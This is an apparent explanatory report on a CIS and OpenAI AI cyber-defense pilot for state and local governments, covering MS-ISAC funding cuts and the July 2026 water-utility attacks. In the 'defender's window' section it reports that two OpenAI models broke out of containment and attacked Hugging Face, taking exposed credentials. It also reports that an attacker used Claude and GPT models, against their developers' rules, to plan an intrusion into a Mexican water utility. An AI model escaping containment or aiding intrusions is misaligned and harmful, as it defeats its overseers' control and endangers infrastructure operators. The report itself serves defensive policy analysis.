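# The Center for Internet Security and OpenAI pilot of AI cyber defense for state and local governments

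## What was announced, and who is involved

In the AI Cyber Defense Pilot, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, help public bodies use AI to find weaknesses in their computer systems and get them repaired. The pilot will start with a group of state, local, tribal and territorial governments and water systems. Officials abbreviate the four kinds of government to "SLTT". A plainer short form is "state and local governments", which includes public schools, hospitals and utilities.

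The Center for Internet Security (CIS) and OpenAI each announced the pilot on September 3, 2026. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised participants access to its security models, guided training and hands-on help. According to CIS (2026), participants are to use these to identify, validate and prioritize findings, support remediation, and bring their security practice closer to the measures CIS recommends.

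### What the terms mean

A town's website for paying water bills has a vulnerability if it shows any bill to anyone who changes the account number in the address bar. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers any weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that someone could exploit. That includes both faulty code and a help desk's practice of resetting passwords for anyone who phones.

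A finding is a report that a vulnerability may exist. For example, an AI model reading the website's code might flag the line that fetches bills by account number. The finding might be wrong, because another part of the program may already check who has logged in. To validate it, a tester logs in to a copy of the site as one resident and tries to open a neighbor's bill. If the bill appears, the vulnerability is real and an attacker could use it. A town with forty findings then has to prioritize them, and it will probably put a flaw that lets a stranger into the payroll system ahead of one that exposes water bills.

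Remediation deals with the danger itself, though not necessarily through a perfect repair. NIST's definition of *remediation* includes neutralizing a vulnerability or the likelihood that anyone exploits it. The town can install a patch that makes the site check whose bill it is showing, or take the page offline until the supplier delivers the patch.

Water systems also use operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or run physical equipment, such as the controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low. The examples in NIST's *operational technology* entry include industrial control systems, building management systems and fire control systems. The distinction matters for the pilot because a botched fix to a pump controller may cut off a town's water, whereas one to the billing site may lose the town a day's payments. Axios cautioned in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical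 infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* that many operators also need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems, a shortage that services and training alone will not fix.

### The organizations

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) began in 2000 by writing "Benchmarks", which are recommended secure settings for operating systems, routers and other common products. In 2015 it took over the list of security measures now called the CIS Controls. Tony Sager, a senior vice president at CIS, tells this history in the organization's *20 Years of Creating Confidence in the Connected World*. CIS lists the Controls in order of priority and calls the most basic group "essential cyber hygiene".

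The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) started as a regional cooperative inside New York State government and joined the Center for Internet Security (CIS) in 2010. CIS's *What is an ISAC?* defines an information sharing and analysis center as an organization that collects and analyzes threat information and passes it to members along with tools for reducing their risk. According to CIS's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center* page, the MS-ISAC does this for state and local governments, provides round-the-clock monitoring and help during incidents, and gives priority to members with few resources. Since 2025 it has depended on members' fees instead of federal money.

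OpenAI, which develops the GPT models and ChatGPT, already had a large public-sector business before the pilot. OpenAI reports in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) that more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements.

Daybreak is OpenAI's program for giving vetted defenders its models and tools for authorized security work. It launched in May 2026 and was divided in August into two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*. Daybreak also has users outside the United States. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists work with NATO's communications agency and says Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

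### Two descriptions of one pilot

CIS and OpenAI announced the same program, but their descriptions differ enough that a reader could reasonably mistake it for two. CIS calls it the "AI Cyber Defense Pilot". OpenAI gave it no title, describing it as a "public sector and water-focused pilot" with the MS-ISAC, and did not mention CIS, the MS-ISAC's parent. CIS referred to "OpenAI's technology" and did not mention Daybreak or water, though its phrase "critical infrastructure organizations" is broad enough to include waterworks. CIS's release links the two announcements by including a statement from an OpenAI executive about the company's partnership with "CIS and the MS-ISAC".

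CIS wants participants that vary in size, region and how well developed their cyber defenses already are. That mix makes sense if the purpose is to learn whether the same help works for both a large state agency and a small town. OpenAI described an initial group of public sector and water system defenders. The two accounts are compatible, but a group made up largely of water systems would teach CIS less about schools or county offices. CIS also wrote that participants would include members of the MS-ISAC community, which doesn't rule out organizations outside it.

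Neither announcement lists the participants, gives their number or explains how they are selected. *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) noted at the time that OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the initial group. Governments, infrastructure operators and nonprofits can request support through the Daybreak website, but OpenAI offers that route for its wider program and does not present it as an application to the pilot.

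CIS and OpenAI also describe the pilot's purpose differently. CIS wrote that the pilot would "evaluate" AI's potential to help organizations detect risks faster, set better priorities, strengthen basic security hygiene and prepare for attacks, and it plans to publish what it learns. This describes an experiment, which could in principle give a disappointing result. OpenAI wrote of training and supporting defenders and of developing "a repeatable approach that can be expanded over time", perhaps eventually across the thousands of organizations that the MS-ISAC serves. That reads more like the first stage of a rollout. A pilot can be both, but an organization that has already decided to expand a program has less reason to look hard for evidence against expanding it.

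CIS expects participants to use the technology to "support" remediation, and OpenAI committed to helping them "coordinate" it. Neither promised to carry out the repairs itself, so installing patches is presumably still up to each government or its software suppliers.

### What Calkin and Baker want from it

Brian Calkin, the chief technology and innovation officer at CIS, presented the pilot as a way to understand how AI can help organizations make smarter decisions, respond faster and concentrate on the risks that matter most. He hopes the lessons will be useful to communities across the country. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the pilot started with state and local governments because they are among the most heavily targeted organizations in the country and among those with the fewest resources, and because AI has reduced the skill and time needed to scan for weaknesses and automate attacks.

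In CIS's release, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, spoke of a "defender's window," a limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI (the most capable current models) to close security gaps before attackers exploit them. Baker wants the pilot to bring that opportunity to smaller and poorly funded teams that protect essential services, and to extend what works to other communities. This emphasis on getting the tools to people soon conflicts slightly with Calkin's emphasis on what CIS could learn, because careful evaluation takes time and a limited window is a reason to act quickly.

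The choice of the MS-ISAC as a partner follows from a plan OpenAI described in April. Help Net Security reported in *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that the company meant to reach smaller infrastructure providers through intermediaries, and that Baker wanted it to work through the channels governments already used to share intelligence and respond to incidents. The MS-ISAC is one such channel, and a small water district that would not think to apply to an AI company may already get threat warnings from it and know whom to call there.

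CIS and OpenAI both signed *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI's open letter of August 27. One of its requests, Infosecurity Magazine reported, was that frontier AI companies provide responsible access to their models and support in using them, especially for critical infrastructure organizations. The pilot, announced a week later, is a small example of such access and support.

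### Where the pilot sits among OpenAI's programs

OpenAI made several announcements under similar names on September 3. The broadest was Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a worldwide commitment of $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented it that day to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters. Daybreak for America is the US part of that commitment and covers all of OpenAI's work to protect American water, electricity, local government and banking. OpenAI lists the pilot with the MS-ISAC as one part of Daybreak for America, and Axios describes it the same way. Some coverage uses "Daybreak for America" as another name for the pilot, which makes the pilot sound much larger than CIS or OpenAI has described.

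The mix-up also leads to wrong numbers for the pilot. The 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in OpenAI's announcement are users of Daybreak as a whole, including cybersecurity companies and defense organizations. The more than 35 products and services that OpenAI's partners announced the same day put its models inside security tools that businesses already use. OpenAI also held a meeting that week for utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia, which together provide essential services to more than half the US population. Help Net Security noted that this last figure reflects only who attended the meeting.

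Governments do not need to join the pilot to use Daybreak. On September 10, OpenAI and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government, announced an agreement that offers Daybreak Blue to every verified government entity at half the standard commercial price. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, with what it calls "scaled" training. The pilot differs from this offer by giving a selected group hands-on help and by involving CIS. If participants later do well, the useful comparison will be with governments that had the same models but not the hands-on help.

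### The MS-ISAC's part, and the pilot's length

The MS-ISAC is a division of CIS and helps run the pilot, and its members are among the participants. OpenAI named the MS-ISAC as its partner in training and supporting defenders, and CIS expects the MS-ISAC community's experience to keep the pilot focused on problems that public sector defenders face. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) incorrectly lists the MS-ISAC among the critical infrastructure organizations that the pilot will bring together, and SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot*, a summary of the StateScoop article, repeats the error. StateScoop also dates the announcement to a Friday, but September 3 was a Thursday. The two announcements don't specify how CIS and OpenAI will divide the work, including whose staff will work with a participant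 when a finding turns out to be serious.

It is unclear how long the pilot will last. Cybersecurity Dive reported six months, but CIS gave no length, and OpenAI mentioned six months only as the period in which it aims for recipients to use the $1 billion. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page likewise describes $1 billion in subsidized access "over six months". Cybersecurity Dive spoke to Calkin, so its reporter may have learned the pilot's length from CIS directly, but the article does not attribute the figure to anyone. It also does not mention the six-month target for using the $1 billion, which makes it more likely that the reporter mistakenly applied that timeline to the pilot.

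Six months from the announcement would be early March 2027, a reasonable guess for when OpenAI hopes recipients will have used the subsidized access. The only support for that date as the end of the pilot is one unattributed phrase. Neither CIS nor OpenAI published a start date, so participants could not tell from the announcements how much time they would have.

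## The MS-ISAC and the governments it can reach

CIS and OpenAI are relying on the MS-ISAC to bring small governments into the pilot, but it now reaches far fewer of them. Its membership fell from 18,574 when its federal funding ended on September 30, 2025, to 5,618 in June 2026. Many former members could not afford the fees that replaced the federal money.

### What members get

CIS runs a security operations center for the MS-ISAC, where analysts watch members' networks day and night. They rely partly on sensors that inspect the traffic entering and leaving those networks. If traffic resembles a known attack, a sensor raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to contact the member.

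Another service, Malicious Domain Blocking and Reporting, stops some attacks earlier. When an employee clicks a link in a fraudulent email, the computer must look up the site's address before connecting. The service handles the lookup, checks the site's name against a list of harmful ones and blocks the connection if it finds a match. Members that still have a break-in can ask security experts at the Center for Internet Security to help them respond and repair the damage.

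Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026 that the MS-ISAC was collecting data from about 400,000 devices, nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors and thousands of users of the blocking service. Pooling the data lets an attack on one school district serve as a warning to the rest, so each member's protection depends partly on how many others take part.

The MS-ISAC can pass on a warning quickly, as its response to the conflict in Iran shows. *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* (Kizzee, 2026) describes a call on March 3, days after the conflict began, in which nearly 3,700 people heard about the threat from Iranian hackers. The next day, CIS's red team, which looks for weaknesses as an attacker would, searched state and local networks for likely targets of Iran-linked groups, and the operations center warned 57 organizations in under an hour. Carlos Kizzee, who is responsible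 for the MS-ISAC's strategy, did not report how many of the 57 then fixed anything. Fixing weaknesses takes longer than sending warnings, and many small governments need help with it.

Cybersecurity Dive reported in October 2025 that members pay extra, on top of the basic membership fee, for a vulnerability-analysis service and for CrowdStrike software that monitors individual computers. The pilot would therefore add to what most members have, since the sensors and the blocking service mainly catch attacks already under way.

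### How the federal money ended

Federal support for the MS-ISAC began in 2004, a year after its launch, according to Inside Cybersecurity. By the start of 2025, a federal agreement worth $48.5 million a year allowed governments to join for free. The money came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defense of federal civilian networks.

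The Trump administration withdrew the money in stages. In February 2025 it took back about $1 million, effectively closing an MS-ISAC subgroup for election security. In March it canceled another $10 million, or about $8.5 million by StateScoop's account. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* lists some of the ten categories of work that lost funding, including threat analysis, incident response and outreach to members. CIS spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep the work going. The sensors and the blocking service kept their federal funding until September 30, when the administration let the agreement expire.

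DHS said the work it cut in March was redundant and no longer fit its priorities. As the agreement ran out, CISA pointed to its own free services for state and local governments, including vulnerability scans, phishing assessments, coordination calls and regional advisers. It described the change as a way to strengthen accountability and share responsibility across the country.

CIS's chief executive, John Gilligan, told Cybersecurity Dive that the finding of redundancy was "clearly a mistake" and came from a rushed, AI-assisted analysis by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Gilligan said he sent CISA's leaders a detailed rebuttal and never heard back. He also argued that local governments would not spend scarce money on a service that duplicated a free one. This argument is only partly convincing, since most members did not go on to pay. But those members may have lacked the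 money, so their decision not to pay doesn't prove the service was redundant either.

Robert Beach, the chief technology officer of Cocoa, Florida, and then a member of the MS-ISAC's executive committee, gave a better reply. He said that more than 90% of the state and local threat intelligence CISA distributed came from the MS-ISAC. If he is right, CISA's threat intelligence depended heavily on the service DHS had called redundant. The two do overlap in vulnerability scanning, which CISA offers free. But the services CISA named did not include round-the-clock monitoring of a town's network. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive anonymously that the agency had "nothing new" coming soon to make up for what governments were losing.

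CISA has also lost staff. At a House hearing in May 2026, Representative Delia Ramirez said the agency had roughly 1,100 vacant positions, according to MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants*. CISA says it still communicates regularly with state and local governments and gives them timely intelligence, expertise and free tools.

### What membership costs

A state can buy a membership that covers every eligible public body in its territory or a cheaper one that covers only state agencies. A city, school district or public utility can also join on its own for a fee based on its annual operating budget. Organizations with budgets under $25 million pay the lowest fee, $1,495 a year, which is $500 more than before the federal money ended. Fees in the other four budget tiers rose by between $1,500 and $12,495.

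Kizzee cites a 2025 study that estimated the market value of the services at more than $200,000 for a single organization. That may be a fair estimate of what a large county would pay commercial suppliers. The figure is less relevant to a village that would never have spent that much on security, and for which even $1,495 is a new expense.

Governments with budgets under $25 million can get their first year of membership free under a CIS hardship waiver, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). StateScoop also reported discounts of 50% and six months of deferred billing. In June 2026 the MS-ISAC had 1,592 members in its lowest tier, and 254 of them, about 16%, had a free or discounted membership. Gilligan would not tell Cybersecurity Dive how long CIS would keep subsidizing the MS-ISAC.

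### How many members are left

In June 2026, the MS-ISAC's members were 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local organizations and another 2,895 that belonged because fifteen states paid for them. It had lost 12,956 members, or about 70%, since the previous September.

All 56 states and territories (including Washington, D.C.) were members when the federal money ended, and 23 of them, or 41%, were members in June. Gilligan considered this a "huge success", given the short notice and the state of public budgets. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its technology agency said nearly 500 local organizations lost a shared view of the threats they face. Kentucky left after reviewing its own security programs and deciding membership was not worth the money. Colorado and Michigan also left. Connecticut found the money but was unsure whether it could continue, and Virginia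 was negotiating a smaller agreement.

The 70% figure probably overstates how much activity the MS-ISAC lost. Membership used to be free, so a government could stay on the list for years without using much. When CIS began removing nonpaying members in the spring of 2026, it started with those that used few services. The volume of data from sensors, devices and the blocking service had dipped only slightly by June, and Gilligan said the quality of the threat intelligence was as good as before.

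A National Association of Counties survey of its members, however, found that 78% of respondents used MS-ISAC services in some capacity, Government Technology reported. But counties with staff free to answer a cybersecurity survey may be better organized than the rest, and "in some capacity" could mean only reading the alerts.

The June count predates the July 2026 attacks on water systems and the state budgets that took effect on July 1, which CIS hoped would include money for memberships. Gilligan expected membership to begin stabilizing around the end of 2026, but it could still fall as early memberships come up for renewal. Organizations that joined individually before September 1, 2025 got 18 months for the price of 12, at the lower fees charged at the time. CIS introduced paid membership on June 23, 2025, so these memberships expire between late December 2026 and the end of February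 2027. A town in the lowest tier would then face a fee about 50% higher than the one it first paid.

State-funded memberships can lapse too. The State of Tennessee's *Cyber Communication 2025* (2025) offered local governments one year of membership at the state's expense, starting on October 1, 2025. That year of membership ended less than a month after CIS and OpenAI announced the pilot.

### The people doing the defending

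Many small governments have no security staff. Beach said they could not afford any, and he expected most of them to lose the MS-ISAC's help. A federal grant program had helped Tennessee protect nearly 90,000 computers and other devices on local networks. Kristin Darby, the state's chief information officer, said at the May hearing that many of the local governments could not have installed or maintained that protection themselves.

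John Matelski, the chief information officer of the National Association of Counties, told Cybersecurity Dive that the loss of free membership was not really "a big-versus-small issue," because larger governments have more money but also more demands on it. He's right that large counties may struggle with the fees too, but a county with a few security employees can maintain some protection without the MS-ISAC, while a town with none probably can't. Leaving can also make insurance harder to keep, because insurers consider whether a government belongs to an information sharing center and can call on outside help after an attack.

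It has also become harder to tell which governments are weakest. In June 2026, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps administer several federal grants, stopped requiring recipients to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review. Governments rate their own security on this questionnaire, and a team that does not understand its own systems may rate them too highly. Still, CIS wants pilot participants with different levels of security, and it now has one less source of information for choosing them.

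### Attempts to bring the money back

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed restoring the federal funding. His *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would provide $50 million a year starting in fiscal 2027, slightly more than the MS-ISAC received before the cuts. *Warner Will Introduce Bill to Fund Critical Cyber Information Sharing Program* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) presents the bill as a way to support a program that had given free help to 19,000 organizations. The bill would also require CISA to try to win back former members and report to Congress on how many returned and what kept others out. Warner introduced it on June 8, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

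The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program gives federal money to states, which must pass most of it on to local governments. In August 2025, as the MS-ISAC was moving to paid membership, DHS (2025) barred grant recipients from spending the money on any "costs associated with the Center for Internet Security", including membership fees and services. The department's funding notice lists these costs with other prohibited expenses, including spyware and ransom payments.

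FEMA relaxed the rule on June 16, 2026. Its bulletin, which StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services* quotes, allowed governments to spend grant money on individual services from membership organizations. They still could not spend it on a membership that bundled several services, because FEMA could not match the fee to the cost of each one. StateScoop noted that the bulletin was missing from FEMA's online collection, so an official who checked there could have concluded that the full ban still applied.

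Warner welcomed the bulletin as a reversal by DHS, but it offered little to governments that had already dropped out. According to CIS's membership FAQ, only members can buy additional services. A town would therefore have had to pay the membership fee with other money before it could use a grant to buy network monitoring. In *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* (2026), CIS promised to discuss ways around the problem with the volunteer board temporarily governing the MS-ISAC.

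In October 2026, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that grants could now pay for membership too. This would remove the main obstacle left by the June bulletin. However, FEMA and DHS set the rule, and in June it depended on how CIS itemized its fees. A town's finance officer would be wise to get FEMA's current wording before charging a membership to a grant.

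Even with permission, the grants may not bring many members back. The 2025 round was the program's fourth and last under the original law, and it provided $91.75 million for all the states and territories. Texas had the largest initial allocation, about $4.2 million. Recipients normally have to cover 40% of a project's cost from other sources. The grant could cover up to $897 of a $1,495 membership, leaving at least $598 for the state, the town or a donor to pay.

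States also decide what to fund. According to the Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency's *Apply for a Cybersecurity Grant*, cyber assessments are the only service available in the state's current funding cycle, and local governments can't apply to the federal government directly. So a Pennsylvania town might not be able to use the grant for membership, even though federal rules allow it.

The program's future is also uncertain. MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that Congress had reauthorized it without providing money, but SC Media's *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance* reports that it expired in September 2025 and was not renewed. Neither account describes any new money. A coalition that includes the National Association of State Chief Information Officers has asked for $300 million for the coming year.

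### Whom the pilot can reach

Neither CIS nor OpenAI has said that participants must be paying members. CIS's phrase "MS-ISAC community" could also cover governments that don't pay, because CIS has created a free program for them called MS-ISAC Connect. In February, when some details were still unsettled, Kizzee told Route Fifty that CIS planned to let any organization use the program to meet peers, attend events and see data the MS-ISAC produces. He said CIS did not want to lose touch with the more than 18,000 members who had never had to pay.

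Former members would still be harder to help. According to the CIS membership FAQ, public versions of the MS-ISAC's threat analysis come out about two weeks after members get the full versions, and advisories can take three days to appear on the website. A town outside the MS-ISAC also lacks the sensors and incident response that could help if the pilot found signs of an attack. CIS could invite such a town to take part, but it would know less about the town's systems and might have to provide more help.

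If CIS limited the pilot to paying members, a town's chances of joining would depend partly on its state. In February, Texas, New York and Mississippi were among the states that had bought statewide memberships or were about to, so even very small towns there could belong without paying. Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Missouri had paid only for their state agencies. Towns in those three states, and in Washington and Kentucky, would need to pay their own fees or get waivers.

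The loss of members is not a serious obstacle to recruiting a small initial group. In June, the MS-ISAC still had nearly 1,600 members with budgets under $25 million, enough to find participants with very little money or staff. These members may not be typical of small governments, though, because a town that paid $1,495 for membership or applied for a waiver probably has at least one official who takes cybersecurity seriously.

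The loss matters much more for OpenAI's hope of eventually extending the approach to the thousands of organizations the MS-ISAC serves. Two-thirds of the governments that were once members no longer are, and they likely include a large share of those that most need help. OpenAI can offer them subsidized tools directly, but it would lose the advantage of working through an organization they already know.

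CIS has also cut the MS-ISAC's staff and replaced the welcome session for new members with a self-guided tour of a website. Gilligan explained that it no longer had enough people for the same amount of outreach. The smaller staff could be a problem for a pilot whose main attraction is hands-on help, unless OpenAI supplies most of the people.

Privately owned water companies may need another way to get access. MS-ISAC membership is for public bodies, including public utilities, so these companies generally could not join even if they had the money.

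## The water system attacks and the case for acting quickly

On July 26, 2026, less than six weeks before CIS and OpenAI announced the pilot, intruders began locking staff at American water and wastewater utilities out of their equipment. The attacks started in Minnesota, and by late August reports had come from at least 12 states. OpenAI presents its $1 billion commitment as an extension of the help it offered after the attacks. The attacks are good evidence that small utilities need help quickly, but weaker evidence that they need the newest AI models.

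### How the intruders got in

The intruders targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves. A utility may attach a cellular modem to a controller so staff can check a remote site without driving there. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the affected controllers connected directly to such modems, with no firewall between them and the internet. Anyone who found the right address could try to connect.

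The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the next step in a July 30 alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The intruders connected to two Rockwell Automation controller models, changed the controllers' network addresses and set their own passwords. Utilities' monitoring screens could then no longer find the controllers, and employees who tracked them down could not log in. According to the alert, the intruders turned password protection on, which suggests that some owners never had. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026), an analyst at WaterISAC, the information sharing center for water utilities, also described unsophisticated tactics and weak or missing passwords.

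The effect on service depended on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the treatment plant's pump stopped in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people. The city asked residents to save water while it drew on a storage tank, and workers had the pump running manually within a couple of hours. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night and officials told residents to boil their water. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Other utilities reported flooding. CISA (2026) wrote that the attacks had forced some utilities into "sustained manual operations".

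At least one organization also found altered controller programs at several of its sites. Altered programs are potentially more dangerous than a lockout, which operators notice at once. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a multi-agency advisory updated four days before the Minnesota attacks, describes earlier intrusions that disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. Equipment could then become unsafe without any warning to operators.

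Counts of the attacks vary because they measure different things. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these utilities in its headline, but one utility can have several exposed controllers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compiled a list from press reports and its own analysis. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) tabulates the list as 55 attacks in nine states, including 36 in Minnesota. CSIS rated one attack in Georgia as medium severity and all the others lower.

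CISA said that none of the attacks caused significant disruption. That is fair for the country as a whole, although Cybersecurity Dive reported several temporary water shutoffs. Quick manual work also limited the damage, and a utility with one operator on duty may not always be able to respond as quickly.

### Who was behind the attacks

US intelligence officials suspect Iran of the attacks. The United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026. The July 22 advisory had already blamed an Iranian-affiliated group for attacks on internet-connected controllers, including some at water utilities. An expert who spoke anonymously told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the new wave to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. President Trump instead blamed Minnesota's state government, which he called "grossly incompetent".

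Reports conflict on whether anyone has claimed responsibility. McLaughlin reported on August 12 that neither the Iranian government nor CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard, had done so. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* states that CyberAv3ngers did. The group may have made the claim after McLaughlin's report. A claim would be weak evidence of responsibility, since CSIS notes that Iranian groups publicize and sometimes exaggerate their attacks.

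The government had still not formally accused Iran by August 19, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that Iranian state-sponsored groups had attacked US infrastructure since the war began, and listed water among the sectors increasingly at risk. Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes him describing such attacks as historically localized, with minimal damage to poorly protected facilities. Iran's role in the July wave is still only suspected. Who was responsible matters more to diplomats than to a town's water operator, because a controller with no password is open to any attacker.

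### Whether the attackers used AI

No public evidence shows that the July attackers used AI. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) called the attacks "seemingly AI-assisted" but gave no grounds for it. The July 30 alerts from CISA and from the FBI and EPA don't mention AI, and CSIS attributes the intrusions to basic techniques and extremely weak defenses, so the attacks did not require AI. An attacker could still have used a chatbot to write a script without investigators noticing, or investigators could have noticed and not disclosed it.

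A different campaign may have caused the confusion. On August 19, the National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). In its press release, NSA (2026) said attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. Water treatment was among the targeted sectors.

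The agencies did not identify these attackers. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The FBI had seen only Rockwell controllers affected in the July lockouts. The July 22 advisory lists a Siemens model among the Iranian-affiliated group's targets, so the same people could be behind both campaigns, but the agencies have not said so.

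### Help for the utilities

After the July attacks, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits for its models, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance. OpenAI reports teams used the support to review code and system configurations, validate findings, develop patches and confirm the fixes worked while the water systems kept running.

That would be a useful small-scale test of what the pilot is meant to do if OpenAI had published more about it. OpenAI did not name the teams or say how many vulnerabilities they fixed or how much of the "up to" $1 million they used. It is also unclear whether the work addressed the weaknesses behind the lockouts. For example, a code review of the billing software could not catch a controller that accepts connections from the whole internet, though a configuration review could.

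Texas utilities can also get help from Project Watershed 250, which the White House and the state launched on August 31. It offers security assessments and hands-on repair work, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot*. GovTech's *Texas Cyber Command Joins Federal Water Sector Cybersecurity Pilot* reports that the program is free and that the companies involved include Microsoft and the industrial security firm Dragos. GovTech reports that the pilot will last six months, while Cybersecurity Dive reports 60 days before a national expansion. The White House had been planning it for months before the July attacks, so it was not simply a response to them.

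### The open letter

OpenAI made its general case for speed in the open letter of August 27. It predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and asked organizations to treat cyber defense with the urgency of an ongoing incident. It asked governments to pay for the defense of essential services that lack staff or money. It also recommended that utilities use and test other protections when they cannot patch a system without interrupting service.

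Reports differ on how many organizations signed because the list kept growing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine both put the number at more than 100 on the day of publication. Truță (2026) counted more than 120 a day later in *Big Tech calls for cyber-defense before AI attacks surge*, and OpenAI reported more than 150 on September 3. OpenAI's page for the letter invited more organizations to sign, subject to approval.

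Many of the signers, including Microsoft, Google and Cisco, sell AI or security products and would gain from a surge in spending on cyber defense. This doesn't make the warning wrong, and these companies see more attacks than almost anyone. But the letter gives no data to support its forecast of "coming months", and a town council deciding what to buy this year should consider the signers' financial interest.

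### The "defender's window"

The argument behind the letter is that AI models can find software flaws quickly, and defenders have only a short time to fix them before attackers can find the same flaws. For now, the companies with the most capable models restrict their use for hacking. But other developers are catching up, and some release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision.

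In the summer, two OpenAI models broke out of containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hundreds of AI agents took part and obtained exposed Hugging Face login credentials. The incident is strong evidence that models can carry out an attack, but less direct evidence that they can find unknown flaws, because exposed credentials are a common lapse that people have exploited for decades.

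Attackers had also begun using AI before the "coming months" mentioned in the letter. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organizations, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos examined 350 files and other traces from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write tools, and draw up lists of likely passwords from manufacturers' manuals for control systems, and used OpenAI's GPT models for some of the analysis. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the attacker used the models to move between computers after getting in.

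The Monterrey case weakens the idea that defenders have a clear head start. The attacker used commercial models whose developers forbid such use, and did not need to wait for open-weight models to catch up. But the published accounts describe scripts and password guessing, not the discovery of serious new flaws, which is the ability OpenAI and others are trying to keep from attackers. Defenders may still have a head start in that ability, but they have already lost it in more routine uses of AI.

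Speed also matters once a patch makes a flaw public, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. The threat intelligence company Anomali lists a flaw in SAP's online sales software that attackers were trying to exploit on decoy computers three days after the patch came out in August 2026. A town that installs updates once a month would have been too late. But this is only one flaw, and there is no sign that the attackers used AI, so it can't show that AI has shortened the time between patch and attack.

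If the interval really is a matter of days, using AI to find more flaws has a drawback for small governments. Each new patch protects those who install it promptly, but it also helps attackers target those who don't. A large bank can probably keep up with twice as many patches. A town with one part-time technician may fall further behind unless it also gets help installing them. This is a good reason for the pilot to include hands-on help, and a reason to worry if the search for flaws expands faster than that help does.

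The last step of the argument, that defenders will use the time they have, fits badly with what happened before July. On April 7, the FBI, CISA and other agencies first published their advisory about Iranian attacks on internet-connected controllers. The first attacks in Minnesota came 110 days later. The weakness was public and the main remedy, taking the controller off the open internet, was well known, but more than 100 systems were still exposed when the attacks began.

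Many operators may never have seen the warning. Only about 420 of the country's roughly 151,000 water systems take part in WaterISAC. That is below 1% even when compared with only the third or so that serve homes year-round. Some utilities get alerts through the MS-ISAC or their state instead, but the MS-ISAC has lost most of its members. A few more months of warning would probably help these utilities little unless they had someone to act on it.

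### Old weaknesses, cheaper attacks

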